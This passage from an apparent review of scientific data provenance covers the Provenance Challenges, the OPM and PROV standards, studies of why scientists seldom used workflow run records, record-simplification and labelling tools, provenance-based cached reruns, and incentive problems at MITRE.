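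- **Order.** PLUS needs the definition of an object before any mention of it, because it never alters a record after storing it. OPM allows any order. The importer therefore had to create placeholders and hold them until the definitions arrived, which used more and more memory as the records grew.
- **Missing objects.** An OPM graph may refer to an object without defining it. PASS took advantage of this and sometimes referred to version 1 of a file when only version 0 was in the record, because nothing had changed between the two. The importer could not tell whether a definition was missing or merely late until it reached the end of the file.
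- **Versions.** PASS represents a changing file as a series of versions, and states the type of an object only with the first. PLUS treats every object as fixed. Merging the versions loses information and can create loops in the graph, while OPM had no suitable link for connecting them.
- **Command options.** Some programs accept contradictory options, such as "--ignore-case" and "--case-sensitive", and obey whichever comes last. The order therefore matters, but OPM users had no agreed way to record it.

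The standard check for XML files could confirm that a file had the right fields in the right places, but it would accept a graph in which an object was its own ancestor, even though OPM forbids this.

Size made all of this worse, because a team could clean up a graph of 37 nodes by hand but not one with thousands of objects. The PASS record of the brain atlas contained 42,252 objects with every version counted separately, or 5,479 with the versions merged. The record of unpacking and compiling GNU awk had 152,541 objects and took up 50 megabytes.

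Braun and colleagues concluded that "OPM interoperability is not query interoperability". They recommended additional rules, such as listing an object's ancestors before the object itself and always stating its type. They also proposed including a dictionary of names in each exported file. Suppose PASS identifies a file as object 42, version 7, and PLUS gives it the number 123456789 on import. The dictionary would link the PLUS number to a longer name that identifies the PASS computer where the file originated. If PLUS later sent the record to a third system, it could include the original name.

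A dictionary works as long as each system passes an object's record to the next. It would not have helped the PASS team with MINDSWAP's files, because neither system had received the other's names. It also does not help when someone emails a file without its record and the recipient's system gives the file a new name unconnected to the old one.

### The Challenge that never ran

The organisers planned a fourth and last Provenance Challenge in 2010. In *The Fourth and Last Provenance Challenge*, Moreau and Groth wanted to move beyond scientific workflows to a broader scenario, in which people worked on their own computers and in the cloud and exchanged files over the web. They also wanted to show what provenance was useful for, since they saw "no point capturing provenance if we do not make use of it". Teams would have to demonstrate something that could only be done with provenance that several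 systems could share.

The fourth Challenge would have been the first to require teams to show a benefit. In the earlier Challenges, the organisers chose the questions, and a team succeeded if its system could answer them, whether or not any scientist needed the answers.

About 25 people attended a planning workshop in June 2010, and the organisers chose a crystallography scenario. They planned to have mock-up graphs by the end of November, real records by the end of February 2011 and a final workshop that June. But the work depended on volunteers, and the Provenance Challenge index of pages listed Manchester's interest as "resources permitting (currently none available)".

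Meanwhile, the W3C's incubator group on provenance, which included some of the same people, had led to a working group to write a standard. In May 2011 the organisers ended the fourth Challenge. Moreau and Groth explained that the community did not have time for both, and that the W3C group was already pursuing interoperability with the rigour of a standards body. They called the series a success because it had set the agenda.

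Moreau and Groth were right about the agenda, since the three completed exercises had led to OPM and then to an official standard within seven years. But the W3C group took over only the work on exchange. Moreau and Groth did not say who would take over demonstrating uses that were impossible without provenance, and the Challenge series ended without such a demonstration.

### PROV and the search for a simpler version

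The W3C published its standard, PROV, in April 2013. Its core is close to OPM: it renames "artifact" to "entity" and "process" to "activity", and keeps "agent", "used" and "was generated by". PROV added rules for checking whether a record is logically consistent, which partly provided the checks Braun and colleagues had wanted. It identifies things by web-style names meant to be unique everywhere, and it has a relation, "alternate of", for stating that two entities are versions or descriptions of the same thing.

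With PROV, the PASS team could have recorded in a standard form that MINDSWAP's "AtlasHeader" and its own atlas.hdr were the same file. But the team would still have had to discover the match first, because neither system had recorded it.

Greg Wilson, who founded Software Carpentry to teach programming skills to scientists, read a draft of PROV in December 2012 and responded on the blog Third Bit with *You've Shown Me the C, Now Where's the Python?* The title contrasts C, a programming language that gives detailed control over the computer, with Python, which beginners can use quickly. Wilson found even the introductory guide hard to follow without a background in web data formats. He did not blame the writers, because the subject was difficult, but he thought most scientists would get lost in the detail.

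He asked for a version that would do most of what people needed with much less effort. It should be a strict subset of PROV, work with common file types such as CSV, PDF and PNG, and require scientists to add no more than a couple of function calls to their programs. He thought people might adopt that. In a later addition to the post, he suggested storing provenance inside the files so that it would move with them.

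If each resliced image had contained its own identifier, a program could have matched the image across systems, whatever name PASS or MINDSWAP gave it. However, every program that copied or converted the file would have had to preserve the identifier. Participants in the second Challenge had discussed using checksums, as ES3 did, since renaming a file does not change its checksum. But a checksum identifies only exact copies, so it no longer matches if a program adds even a comment to the file's header.

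More recent projects package the record with the data. *CWLProv* describes such a package for workflows written in the Common Workflow Language, a shared format for workflow descriptions. The package contains the inputs, the outputs, the workflow description, details of the command-line tools and their settings, and a PROV record of the run. It is meant to let someone else repeat the analysis using only its contents.

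This removes one of the obstacles that Taverna met in 2009, because the importing system gets the real workflow description and does not have to invent one. The record can also refer directly to the other files in its package. The designers had bioinformatics in mind and say they expect the packages to be interoperable and portable across platforms, which is a weaker claim than having exchanged them between many systems.

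The Workflow Run RO-Crate working group has continued in this direction. According to WorkflowHub, a registry of scientific workflows, the group defines profiles for recording how a workflow ran in RO-Crate, a general format for packaging research data. A profile is an agreement about what a package should contain and how to describe it, so software that follows the profile can find the inputs, outputs and steps.

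Such packages work best when one workflow produces the whole result and its author publishes everything together. When a second laboratory takes the atlas image from the first laboratory's package, renames it and makes new pictures from it, the two packages connect only if somebody keeps the original identifier or the software compares the files.

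## Why the records did not answer scientists' questions

By 2014, a scientist who used Taverna could record a run, trace a result back to its inputs and export the history in the W3C's standard format. But Alper (2014) observed in *Re-thinking Workflow Provenance against Data-Oriented Investigation Lifecycle* that scientists seldom used that history when they analysed or published their results. Pinar Alper, a doctoral student in the Manchester group that built Taverna, wrote the report for Taverna's developers. She attributed the problem mostly to the content of the records, which described in detail how programs ran but included very little about the science.

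### How much scientists consulted the records

Alper divides a workflow-based investigation into four stages and judges how much use scientists and their software made of provenance in each:

| Stage | Example of a question | Use of provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the workflow | In which version did someone add this step? | intensive |
| Running it | Which service made this run fail? | intensive |
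| Analysing the results | Which results came from searches with a radius of 100? | sporadic |
| Publishing them | Which database did these data come from, and whom should a user cite? | almost none |

VisTrails and Kepler provided most of the support for the design stage, since Taverna kept little history of edits. VisTrails also helped somewhat with analysis, because it could display the results of different settings side by side. But Alper told the developers that provenance had, until recently, mostly been a "write once read never" type of artefact. People did use some records for debugging, so the remark is best taken to mean the records that remained after a run ended.

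Some scientists published their complete run records in a paper's supplementary files, in case somebody wanted to audit the exact steps. Alper writes that they treated the record like a core dump, the copy of a program's memory that a crash leaves behind for programmers. The archives that received the data wanted other information, such as whether the data were original or derived, which species or galaxies they covered, and which sources a user should cite. Scientists or curators entered this by hand, using vocabularies and tools that each field had developed.

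Alper's account is an insider's review based on published research and experience with Taverna. It contains no counts of how often anyone opened or searched a record. Alper was also developing remedies for the problem, which is a reason to discount the account a little. But Alper was telling the group's own developers that people hardly used one of their features, and Carole Goble, who led the group, reviewed the report. Later writings from the same circle offer no firmer evidence. The abstract of *LabelFlow* (2014), which describes one of the remedies, bases a similar judgement on "our experience". In a 2016 doctoral thesis, *Towards Harnessing Computational Workflow Provenance for Experiment Reporting*, Alper conjectured that run records contribute little to the reporting of results.

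Evidence from outside Manchester is consistent with this but does not confirm it. Chapman and Rosenthal thought in 2011 that only a small fraction of scientists used general-purpose provenance tools, but that was also an impression. Johnson, Moreau and colleagues report in *Using the Provenance from Astronomical Workflows* that major telescopes have their own provenance systems and do not release the recorded provenance to astronomers. Some of the disuse was therefore due to lack of access, not to what the records contained. A log of scientists' queries to a provenance store would be better evidence than any of this.

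Alper also allows for the simpler explanation that many projects had no need to ask such questions. The example questions came from a review of research and, according to the report, might not apply to every project. Scientists clearly had a need at the publishing stage, because they were already answering questions about origin by hand. The case for a need is weaker at the analysis stage, and the fourth Provenance Challenge, which might have demonstrated one, never took place.

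### A search for galaxy M31

One workflow that Alper discusses takes a list of galaxy names, looks the galaxies up in online databases and calculates the extinction of each, which is the dimming of its light by dust. One of Alper's examples is a request for all the extinction results that this workflow had produced for the galaxy M31 using coordinates from the Sesame database.

Suppose that an astronomer has run this workflow ten times, each time on a list of 20 galaxies, and that M31 was on three of the lists. The correct answer then consists of at most three results. With an ordinary run record, the search would go roughly as follows:

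1. **Find the runs of this workflow.** The record identifies the workflow, so the astronomer gets all ten runs.
2. **Find the extinction results.** The record gives the name of the output that each value came from. If the designer chose a recognisable name, the astronomer gets 200 values.
3. **Find the runs that included M31.** The record has only references to the lists of names, so the astronomer has to open the files and search them. Three runs remain.
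4. **Find M31's result in each run.** If any step on the path took the whole list at once, every result has all 20 names in its lineage. The astronomer gets 60 results, and 57 of them are for other galaxies.
5. **Check that the coordinates came from Sesame.** The record links the coordinates to everything that the lookup step read, but no link means "retrieved from". The astronomer has to guess from the names of the steps.

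Alper identifies five causes of such difficulties. One is that workflow systems store data separately from the record, which is why the astronomer has to open files in step 3. Separate storage is sensible because a value may be a single number or an enormous image, but it means that no single query can cover both the data and the record. *LabelFlow Framework for Annotating Workflow Provenance* (2018) reports that the developers of a labelling system had this problem with plain run records about a galaxy. They had to scan the data files to find out which node in the lineage graph represented the galaxy before they could query the records.

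Even if the files were in the same database, nothing in the record would identify a value as the name of a galaxy. A text search for "M31" would miss a run in which the astronomer had typed "NGC 224", the same galaxy's name in another catalogue. Designers can annotate a workflow in advance, for instance by declaring that a certain output is an image. But such a declaration has to hold for every run, so it cannot specify whether the image shows M31 or M33, which depends on what the astronomer enters for each run.

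The 57 unwanted results appear because the lineage is coarse, and it is coarse because the steps are black boxes. Researchers had built prototypes with much finer lineage by restricting the steps to operations that software can analyse, such as database queries or programs in Pig Latin, a language for processing large data sets. According to Alper, no workflow system in active use had adopted these prototypes, and the restriction would have ruled out most of the programs and web services that scientists wanted to run.

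Each link in the recorded lineage means only that one item influenced another. The link looks the same whether the input was the query that retrieved the output or an uncleaned version of the same data. The PROV standard has a more specific relation, "derivation", which covers cases such as the revision of an existing item. Taverna cannot determine whether a black-box step did this, so it does not record derivations, and Alper thought that was right.

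The remaining cause Alper gives is clutter from adapters, which are steps that only compose requests, unpack replies or change formats. The report's example is a Taverna workflow that counts solar flares. It gets a list of active regions on the Sun from one catalogue, searches a second catalogue for flares near each region, and adds the number of flares to the region's entry. It also needs steps that write each query, parse each reply and drop the empty ones. The run record stores the text of a query in the same way as the flare count. Records of complex workflows often contain the same data more than once, for example as a whole table and again as separate lines.

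Teams in the Provenance Challenge had answered questions much like the one about M31, including one that depended on a number inside a header file. Alper explains that most of them first added information from the data files to the record, then wrote the queries by hand for the challenge. They showed that a provenance specialist with time to prepare could get an answer, but not that an astronomer with an ordinary record and a free afternoon could.

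### How much of a workflow is housekeeping

Clutter is the easiest of these causes to measure, because the steps of each kind can be counted from a workflow description. *Common Motifs in Scientific Workflows*, by Garijo, Alper and colleagues, classifies the steps of 177 workflows by function, as retrieval, preparation, movement, cleaning, analysis or visualisation. Of these workflows, 111 came from Taverna and 66 from Wings, a system in which developers describe tools and data in advance. In most scientific fields, preparation accounted for more than 60% of the steps.

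The group then extended the study to VisTrails and to Galaxy, a workflow system for bioinformatics. Alper's report counts 260 workflows from four systems and ten fields. On average, up to 70% of the steps in a workflow only prepared or organised data, and the remaining 30% or so did the work that a scientist would want to report. The words "up to" suggest that 70% is a maximum rather than an average. The study's data page, *Common Motifs in Scientific Workflows*, lists 264 workflows: 129 from Taverna, 89 from Wings, 26 from Galaxy and 20 from VisTrails. The 70% figure therefore mainly describes Taverna and Wings, and it does not cover Kepler.

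Some workflows have more than 50 steps. If 70% of the steps prepare or organise data, a 50-step workflow would have 35 such steps and 15 that a paper might mention. By contrast, only the three convert steps in the brain atlas workflow, a fifth of the total, are plainly changes of format. Its 11-step lineage is short enough to read in full, so teams in the Challenge had little reason to work on finding the important steps in a long lineage.

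The amount of housekeeping depended heavily on the system. In genomics, steps that composed requests or unpacked replies made up 60% of data preparation in Taverna and 25% in Wings. A Taverna workflow has to translate between the formats of independent services. Wings uses tools that somebody has already adapted to a common set of data types, and it moves files between computers out of the user's sight. Much of the clutter in Taverna's records thus came from its openness to independent services, which had attracted biologists to it.

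### What scientists did instead

Scientists who wanted to trace a result's origin later often built that information into the workflow. Alper calls this "self-provenance collection" and describes two forms.

Two workarounds let scientists find results without searching the provenance record. One was to put parameters into the names of files or outputs. If the astronomer's workflow had saved its results under names such as "M31_sesame_extinction.csv", the astronomer could have found the results for M31 by glancing at a list of files. The other was to turn intermediate results into workflow outputs. Taverna shows outputs to the user at the end of a run, so a scientist who has made an interesting intermediate table an output does not need to look for it in the record. However, each added output also adds a link to the workflow diagram, which makes the diagram harder to read.

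Many designers also grouped steps into sub-workflows, which appear as single steps at the top level, so the workflow description explained the method more clearly. Alper reports that scientists considered this description the most important part of the provenance of their results, although provenance researchers sometimes overlooked it. Scientists who could see the method in a five-box diagram had less reason to open a run record.

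File names can change, and they contain only what the designer thought to include. An astronomer whose file names gave the galaxy but not the source of the coordinates still could not tell where the coordinates came from. But reading a file name requires no query language. The name remained after Taverna closed and discarded the run record from memory, and it usually stayed with the file when somebody emailed it. Observatories also keep provenance with the file. Johnson and colleagues note that most provenance in astronomy is in the headers of images in FITS, the field's standard file format.

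Scientists went to some trouble with workarounds to keep track of settings and intermediate results for their reports, so a lack of need cannot fully explain why they ignored the records.

### Hiding the routine steps

Some researchers tried to make records shorter, and others tried to add the missing scientific information. They tested whether their systems could simplify a record or answer chosen questions. This is easier to test than whether scientists would consult the records more often.

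ZOOM, from the University of Pennsylvania, leaves it to each user to decide which steps matter. Davidson, Cohen-Boulakia and colleagues, in *Provenance in Scientific Workflow Systems*, explain the procedure. The user marks the relevant steps in the workflow description, and the software sorts all the steps into groups that meet three conditions:

1. A group contains at most one relevant step, which gives the group its meaning.
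2. The grouping neither adds nor removes a dependency between relevant steps.
3. The number of groups is as small as possible.

When a user asks about a result's history, ZOOM shows only the data that passed from one group of steps to another. In one example, a workflow aligns genetic sequences, refines the alignment, searches for possible evolutionary trees and computes a consensus tree. Joe marks the refinement, the search and the consensus as relevant, so ZOOM hides the unrefined alignment. Mary marks only the refinement and the consensus, so ZOOM also hides the candidate trees from her. Joe and Mary therefore see different but correct histories of the same tree.

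Cohen-Boulakia, Biton and colleagues applied such views to a variation of the brain-atlas workflow in *Addressing the Provenance Challenge using ZOOM*. One view groups align_warp with reslice, groups slicer with convert, and leaves softmean on its own. In the original workflow, this would reduce the lineage of the Atlas X Graphic from 11 steps to six. It would also reduce the earlier data items from 25 to 20 by hiding the slice and the four sets of warp parameters. A view can hide too much if it puts the whole workflow in a single group. A query about the history of a resliced image then returns nothing, because the image never leaves the group.

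A ZOOM user has to mark the steps of every workflow separately. Alper's group tried to avoid this with Workflow Summaries, which uses rules about kinds of steps. Somebody first labels each step with its function, such as retrieval, format transformation or extraction. A rule then pairs a function with an action. "Collapse" merges a step with its neighbour, and "eliminate" removes the step and connects what came before it directly to what came after. Because the rules refer to functions, a laboratory can write them once and apply them to any workflow with labelled steps.

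Alper, Belhajjame and Goble (2016), in *Automatic vs Manual Provenance Abstractions*, compared both systems with the work of a human designer. They chose a text-mining workflow from myExperiment whose designer had organised 19 steps into five sub-workflows. These fetch the contents of documents, extract the text, clean it, pick out the sentences and find technical terms. The researchers dissolved the sub-workflows and had each system simplify the result. They then looked at the steps and the data ports (the inputs and outputs of steps) that remained on the main path, and counted how many the designer had also left visible:

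| Method | Steps that match the designer's | Data ports that match the designer's |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate all adapters | 5 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Collapse all adapters | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Collapse selected adapters | 5 of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| ZOOM, with the analytical steps marked | 5 of 7 | 0 of 6 |

All four methods recovered the designer's five steps, but three kept none of the data that the designer had chosen to show. The workflow's web services return output wrapped in XML, and an adapter then extracts the useful part, which the designer wanted to show. A method that eliminates the adapter keeps the wrapped output instead. Collapsing every adapter had a similar effect. In one case, the group that fetches a PDF file ended with a request to the next service, with the file's contents packed inside an XML message.

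The selective rules did better because they reflected the way designers use adapters. They merged a step that prepares a request with the service that receives it, and a step that unpacks a reply with the service that sent it. Half of the remaining ports matched the designer's, though the path still had nine steps, compared with five in the designer's version.

The test covered one workflow and used one designer's choices as the standard of correctness. Alper and colleagues defend this standard by saying that they had never found two people's groupings of the same workflow to compare. The result is still believable, because the mismatch has a clear cause that is likely to recur wherever services wrap their output, and because the researchers were reporting poor scores for their own system.

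Two of ZOOM's seven groups contained only adapters. ZOOM treats every input and output of the whole workflow as important and preserves the dependencies between them, even when an input is only a technical setting. It does this because hiding steps can make lineage less precise than what the engine recorded. In the designer's sub-workflow for finding terms, for example, one output does not depend on the list of sentences, but it seems to depend on every input once the sub-workflow is shown as a single step.

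Careless grouping can also make a lineage graph nonsensical. Karsai, Fekete and colleagues built an interface, described in *Clustering Provenance*, that lets people group any items they select. In their example, a script produces a summary from several sources of fitness data. If a user groups the summary with one of those sources, the group is both an input and an output of the script, which makes the lineage circular. The software can prevent this by adding every item on a path between the selected ones to the group, but that hides more than the user asked for. An early version of the interface also gave groups random names, which made the graph incomprehensible until the user typed in better ones. In 2016 Karsai and colleagues still described designing interfaces that help people understand provenance as an "unsolved problem".

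### Adding the scientific information

Even a perfectly simplified lineage graph would not let the astronomer search for M31, so other remedies attached scientific descriptions to the data.

The idea was not new in 2014. An earlier Taverna project, which *Mining Taverna's semantic web of provenance* describes, had used semantic annotations to help answer the Provenance Challenge questions. LabelFlow, from Alper's group, was meant to produce annotations that could change from run to run without anyone typing them in. For the extinction workflow, it would work roughly like this:

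1. The designer marks the kind of processing that each step does, with the same categories that Workflow Summaries uses.
2. Somebody who knows the field supplies small functions that read data and extract labels. One of them might find a galaxy's name in an input and attach the label "galaxy: M31".
3. From the marked workflow and these functions, the software generates a labelling pipeline, a second series of steps that goes through the record and the data of a finished run.
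4. The pipeline passes labels from one item to the next. A step that only changes the format of its input, for example, can pass on the label unchanged.

The astronomer could then search any number of runs for extinction results labeled "galaxy: M31" without opening the files. The team tried this on an astronomy workflow and found that it could answer its reporting questions more completely with labels than with the plain record.

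Labels do not make lineage more precise, however. When a step takes a list of 20 names and returns 20 results, the links do not show which result should get the label for M31. Assigning it correctly requires either a finer record or a function that finds the name in the result itself. Somebody also has to write the functions for each field and mark the steps of each workflow. Alper struggled to mark up Taverna workflows because the workbench offered only free-text notes for ordinary workflows.

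The marks on the steps would need upkeep, like the annotations that Missier and colleagues proposed. Garijo and colleagues studied why authors on myExperiment had revised their workflows and classed 40% of the changes as general maintenance, mostly repairs after something outside the workflow had changed. Another 18% improved the documentation, so authors were evidently willing to explain their workflows to other people, but they would have had to check the marks after each repair.

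Alper suggested a simpler method to the Taverna developers, in which a workflow's designer would select a few important ports, such as those for a search radius or a start time, and Taverna would store their values with the run record. If the designer of the extinction workflow had selected the port for galaxy names, the astronomer could have used a query to find the three runs with M31. Like the extra output that the Kepler team added for the third Provenance Challenge, this method helps only if the designer anticipates the question.

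Wings and Galaxy went further and built description into the system. In both, data have types that specify which attributes the data can have. The system fills in the values while a workflow runs. An output of the type "galaxy image" could therefore have an attribute for the galaxy, with the value M31 in one run and M33 in the next. Alper names these two systems as exceptions, because their users could ask questions of this kind without preparing the record first.

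This worked because the developers of Wings and Galaxy controlled what went into a workflow. In Wings, somebody has to add tools and data to the system before a scientist can use them in a workflow. Galaxy has a predefined set of types for bioinformatics, so an astronomer would have to start by creating new ones. A Taverna user could find a service on the web and use it in a workflow the same day, but usually had no description of the data it returned.

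Taverna's developers tried "components" as a compromise. These are families of steps designed to work together, with annotations on their inputs and outputs. Components hide the adapters inside them, so they also shorten the record. They do not help with services that nobody has packaged this way. By 2014 the annotations helped designers combine components correctly, but Taverna did not yet pass the annotations on to the data a run produced.

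## Where recorded lineage was used, and who paid for it

Run records proved most useful for avoiding repeated work. A scientist who changes one setting in a workflow usually needs to rerun only part of it, and software can use the records of earlier runs to work out which part. The scientist does not have to write a query or interpret a lineage graph. Recording slows a run, but the same scientist gets that time back on the next one. But in larger organisations, the people who had to supply the records often did not benefit from them.

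### Rerunning only what changed

The method gives each result an identifier computed from the way it was made. Koop, Santos and colleagues (2010), in *Bridging Workflow and Data Provenance using Strong Links*, define one for VisTrails. Every step m has a label ℓ(m), which consists of its type and settings. Every link c has a label ℓ(c) for the ports it connects. The full description of a step, S(m), also includes the descriptions of all the steps before it:

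S(m) = ℓ(m) + Σ [S(source of c) + ℓ(c)], taken over every link c that leads into m

The plus signs mean the software joins the pieces of text end to end. It then computes a hash of the result, a short code that serves as the step's signature. For an input file, the software hashes the contents, so editing a scan changes the signatures of all the steps that depend on it, while renaming the scan changes none of them.

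When a user runs the workflow, VisTrails starts from the final steps and works backwards:

1. It looks for the step's signature in the cache, a store of earlier results.
2. If the signature is there, it takes the stored result and ignores everything further back.
3. If not, it applies the same procedure to the steps that supply the inputs, runs the step, and stores the result under its signature.

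In the brain-atlas workflow, a new setting for one slicer changes the signatures of that slicer and the convert step after it, so only two of the 15 steps have to run. A new setting for one align_warp step affects nine: that step, one reslice, softmean, and all the slicer and convert steps. The last column below assumes that each align_warp takes 100 seconds, that every other step takes ten, and that the steps run one after another:

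| Change | Steps that rerun | Results reused from | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting of one convert | 1 | 14 steps | 10 seconds |
| Setting of one slicer | 2 | 13 steps | 20 seconds |
| Setting of softmean | 7 | 8 steps | 70 seconds |
| Setting of one align_warp | 9 | 6 steps | 180 seconds |
| A different reference scan | 15 | none | 510 seconds |

Coarse lineage does little harm here, because if the record includes an input that did not affect a result, the worst outcome is an unnecessary rerun. The software also needs no information about whether a value is the name of a galaxy, or what another laboratory calls the same file. Most of the problems that made lineage hard for scientists to use therefore did not arise.

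A missing dependency is more serious. If a step reads a file that nobody listed as an input, and the file changes, the signature stays the same and the user gets an outdated result. The same can happen when somebody corrects the program behind a step, because the default label contains only the step's type and settings. Developers could write a fuller label for a type of step, but they had to think to do it.

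### Reruns in Kepler, VisTrails and later systems

Kepler's version came from an earlier VisTrails algorithm. *Provenance Collection Support in the Kepler Scientific Workflow System* (Altintas, Barney and Jaeger-Frank, 2006) describes a "Smart Rerun" button beside the ordinary run button. Pressing it makes the software search backwards from the final steps for stored results. The software replaces the steps that led to each stored result with a "Stream Actor", which replays the tokens those steps had produced. The tokens can come from any earlier run, and two branches of a workflow can use results from different runs. A scientist who tries a second slicer setting and then goes back to the first would not have to rerun anything.

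Some steps, such as a search of a remote database that other people update, give different answers at different times. Kepler's users could mark such a step as non-cacheable, and Kepler then ran it and everything that depended on it every time. Users could also choose to keep the old answer, which was better for recreating a past result exactly. According to Altintas and colleagues, VisTrails at that time treated every step as if it always gave the same output for the same input. By 2010, VisTrails developers could also mark steps as non-cacheable, and the system removed any results that depended on them from its cache after each run.

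VisTrails at first kept its cache in memory, so the cache was lost when the user closed the program. Koop and colleagues added a permanent cache, which kept the files in a version-control system. Saving every intermediate result would have slowed the workflow, so the user had to insert a special step wherever a result was worth keeping.

They tried it with the physicists of the ALPS project, two of whom were co-authors. One ALPS workflow simulates a model of copper oxide materials, calculates how strongly the model responds to a magnetic field at different temperatures, and fits a curve to the results. The fit depends on which range of temperatures the physicist includes. ALPS simulations can take from a few minutes on a laptop to weeks on a large cluster. With the simulation's output in the cache, a physicist, or a colleague with access to the same disk, could try many temperature ranges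 and rerun only the fit and the plots.

Koop and colleagues report that ALPS users had often repeated simulations just to be sure that their data came from the latest code and input files. Signatures made some of this checking unnecessary. The physicists also embedded provenance in their data and figures, and found it "invaluable" when working with people at other institutions. This is one of the few reports of scientists using provenance while analysing results. It comes from the developers and their collaborators, who give no figures for how often anyone did so or how much time the cache saved.

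Altintas and colleagues also wrote only that smart reruns had the potential to save scientists hours. Ooms (2009) measured the benefit in *Provenance Management in Practice*, a master's thesis from the University of Twente. Ooms used a provenance archive based on the Open Provenance Model as the cache for OligoRAP, a large life-science workflow. Reusing the results of three tasks improved performance by 19%. By comparison, turning the original program into a workflow and running parts of it in parallel had made it about twice as fast. A cache saves more time when unchanged steps take up more of the running time and when the software can find old results quickly. Ooms had to rewrite the queries and add database indexes to make the lookups efficient.

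Widely used workflow systems now use records of earlier runs to decide which steps to rerun, which is the clearest sign that the idea worked. When a user restarts a workflow with the option `-resume`, Nextflow hashes each task's script, inputs and details such as the software container, and reuses the outputs of an earlier task with the same hash. By default it identifies a file by path, size and modification time, which avoids reading huge files but can cause needless reruns after somebody copies them. Snakemake follows the older program Make, which reruns a step when its output is missing or older than an input. Newer versions also keep a small record for each output and rerun the step if its code, settings or software environment has changed.

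Users of either system benefit from recorded lineage even if they don't know the word. Chapman made a similar point about the earlier systems in a 2011 talk, *Do people want provenance and are they prepared to pay for it?* In the slides, Chapman advises developers to find reasons unrelated to provenance for using a provenance system, and says this strategy worked for the creators of scientific workflow systems. Scientists had adopted those systems to run their analyses, and the systems also recorded lineage.

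### Costs and gains in a chain of intelligence analysts

It is harder to give each person a reason to contribute when a record depends on several people. Chapman and Rosenthal tried to do this at MITRE for a military sponsor whose analysts collected observations and turned them into threat assessments. They give the participants invented names. Alice produces observations. Betty, a case manager, finds useful items and passes them on. Carl writes software that combines data from many systems, and Doug uses the data to write a threat assessment. All four work for an organisation called Ernie. Some of the work takes place in Palantir, a commercial analysis program.

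Everyone would have to contribute something. They might have to install connectors between their own tools and the provenance system, enter some information by hand, or help pay for the infrastructure. Chapman and Rosenthal therefore looked for a separate reward for each participant:

| Participant | Contribution to the record | Proposed reward | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, source | her data and how she produced them | a display showing managers which missions used her work | no incentive found |
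| Betty, case manager | information about her earlier sources | a better search tool | none |
| Carl, developer | the tools and data he used | advertising for his skills | used the records for debugging |
| Doug, analyst | the sources of his assessment | automatic citations | none |
| Palantir, software vendor | connections to the provenance system | a selling point | none |
| Ernie, organisation | money and maintenance | easier audit records | used the records for reports |

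Carl's data passed through many systems whose inner workings he could not see. He was won over by being able to trace an error back through them, not by the advertising. Ernie had to write "After Action Reports", which assess the process, methods and sources used in a particular situation. The organisation was willing to install and maintain a provenance system because it made these reports easier to write.

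But Ernie received patchy service because other people in the chain had not agreed to take part. Alice mattered most, since every path begins with a source, and Chapman and Rosenthal call her their "one disappointment". They also attribute the gaps to others, since a path breaks if Betty records nothing.

Gaps in lineage are especially harmful when intelligence analysts need to check whether reports are independent. Suppose Doug has two reports of the same troop movement and treats them as independent confirmation. A complete lineage graph might show that both came from a single observation by Alice, but if either path has a gap, the reports still look independent. Long chains have many gaps even when people record most of their work. If four people each record 80% of their work, and their omissions are unrelated, only about 41% of the paths through all four will be complete (0.8⁴).

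Chapman summarised the problem as "a global benefit with a local cost". The talk also gave some rare figures for labour. Connecting three tools to MITRE's PLUS system took 49 hours for the first, 4.25 for the second and 1.3 for the third, including installation, testing, debugging and the rest of the code. A project manager could hardly have budgeted for the work without looking closely at each tool.

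The MITRE case is a single project, and the people who described it do not say how many reports Ernie wrote or how many errors Carl found. Their account of the failure is believable because they wanted provenance to succeed and had no motive to exaggerate. It also fits Alper's finding that people used run records much more for debugging than for analysis or publication. A scientist debugging a workflow benefits immediately, as Carl did. A scientist who annotates a published result so that strangers can judge it is closer to Alice, because most of the benefit goes to those strangers.

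Those strangers do seem to want the information. Chapman's slides include a study by Devan Ray Donaldson and Kathleen Fear of the University of Michigan, who interviewed 17 researchers in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, about details such as who had produced a data set, when, and with which equipment and analysis tools. None considered any of these details unnecessary. The details gave them some provisional trust in the data, and information about quality and authorship gave them more. However, it is easy to say in an interview that provenance is useful, and everybody at MITRE had also agreed that it was a good idea.

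### Mandates

An organisation can try to solve the incentive problem by making provenance compulsory. American officials had tried this since at least 2003, when the Department of Defense's data strategy called for the "pedigree" of each data asset to be known so that users could assess the authority of a source. A 2007 directive required data to be understandable in terms of their sources and methods, among other things. In 2010, a presidential advisory council proposed that every unit of health data carry a mandatory provenance tag.

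Chapman and Rosenthal welcomed these documents as evidence that some leaders understood the need. But the mandates often came without money, and organisations had become expert in "getting the box checked" without providing anything useful. People who have to supply information without a reason of their own tend to supply it badly. Chapman and Rosenthal give the example of the document properties in Microsoft Word, which many people leave blank. The MITRE project had a clear mandate from its programme manager, but provenance still wasn't a priority for the participants.

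A minimal record can satisfy such a rule but be of little use for tracing errors. Chapman noted that many fields already had "1-hop" provenance, which names only the immediate source of an item, and gave an international standard for health documents as an example. If the brain atlas had only 1-hop provenance, the record of the Atlas X Graphic would name only the slice it came from, so nobody could use it to find the pictures affected by a corrupt scan.

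Seltzer's 2009 forecast relied on a law to create demand for provenance. The MITRE experience suggests that a law would create records, but their quality would depend on whether somebody used them and complained about the gaps. Chapman suggested collecting provenance as part of a task that people already had to do. Companies seeking drug approval have to submit their research to the Food and Drug Administration, which was moving towards a standard format. A program could collect provenance while preparing the submission, much as accounting software collects what a household needs for its taxes.

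### The tools lost their developers

Scientists may also have stopped using lineage because they stopped using the systems that recorded it. Kepler's last release, version 2.5, came out in October 2015. The last release of VisTrails, 2.2.4, came out in May 2016, and Taverna's, 3.1, that July. In 2014, Taverna had joined the incubator of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Its developers voted in 2020 to retire it because work on it had stopped, according to *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility*.

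This can't be the main explanation, because all three systems were still producing releases when Chapman and Rosenthal described the slow adoption of provenance in 2011 and when Alper wrote about unread records in 2014. In *myExperiment 2.0*, Soiland-Reyes counted about 85,000 downloads of Taverna as of February 2012. The myExperiment site had around 5,000 registered users and 2,200 workflows from some 21 systems. Downloads overstate the number of regular users, but Taverna was plainly still available when scientists were ignoring its run records. Its end explains why nobody fixed the shortcomings that Alper had identified.

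Many scientists had never moved all their work into a workflow system. In *Provenance-Enabled Automatic Data Publishing*, Frew, Janée and Slaughter argue that much scientific data production takes place outside such systems, in one-off scripts and old programs. Even people who use a workflow system may leave it for a quick experiment. The three give no figures, and their argument favours their own system, ES3, which records scripts. But a workflow engine's records do miss work done outside it. If a scientist corrects a table by hand between two Taverna runs, neither run record explains the change.

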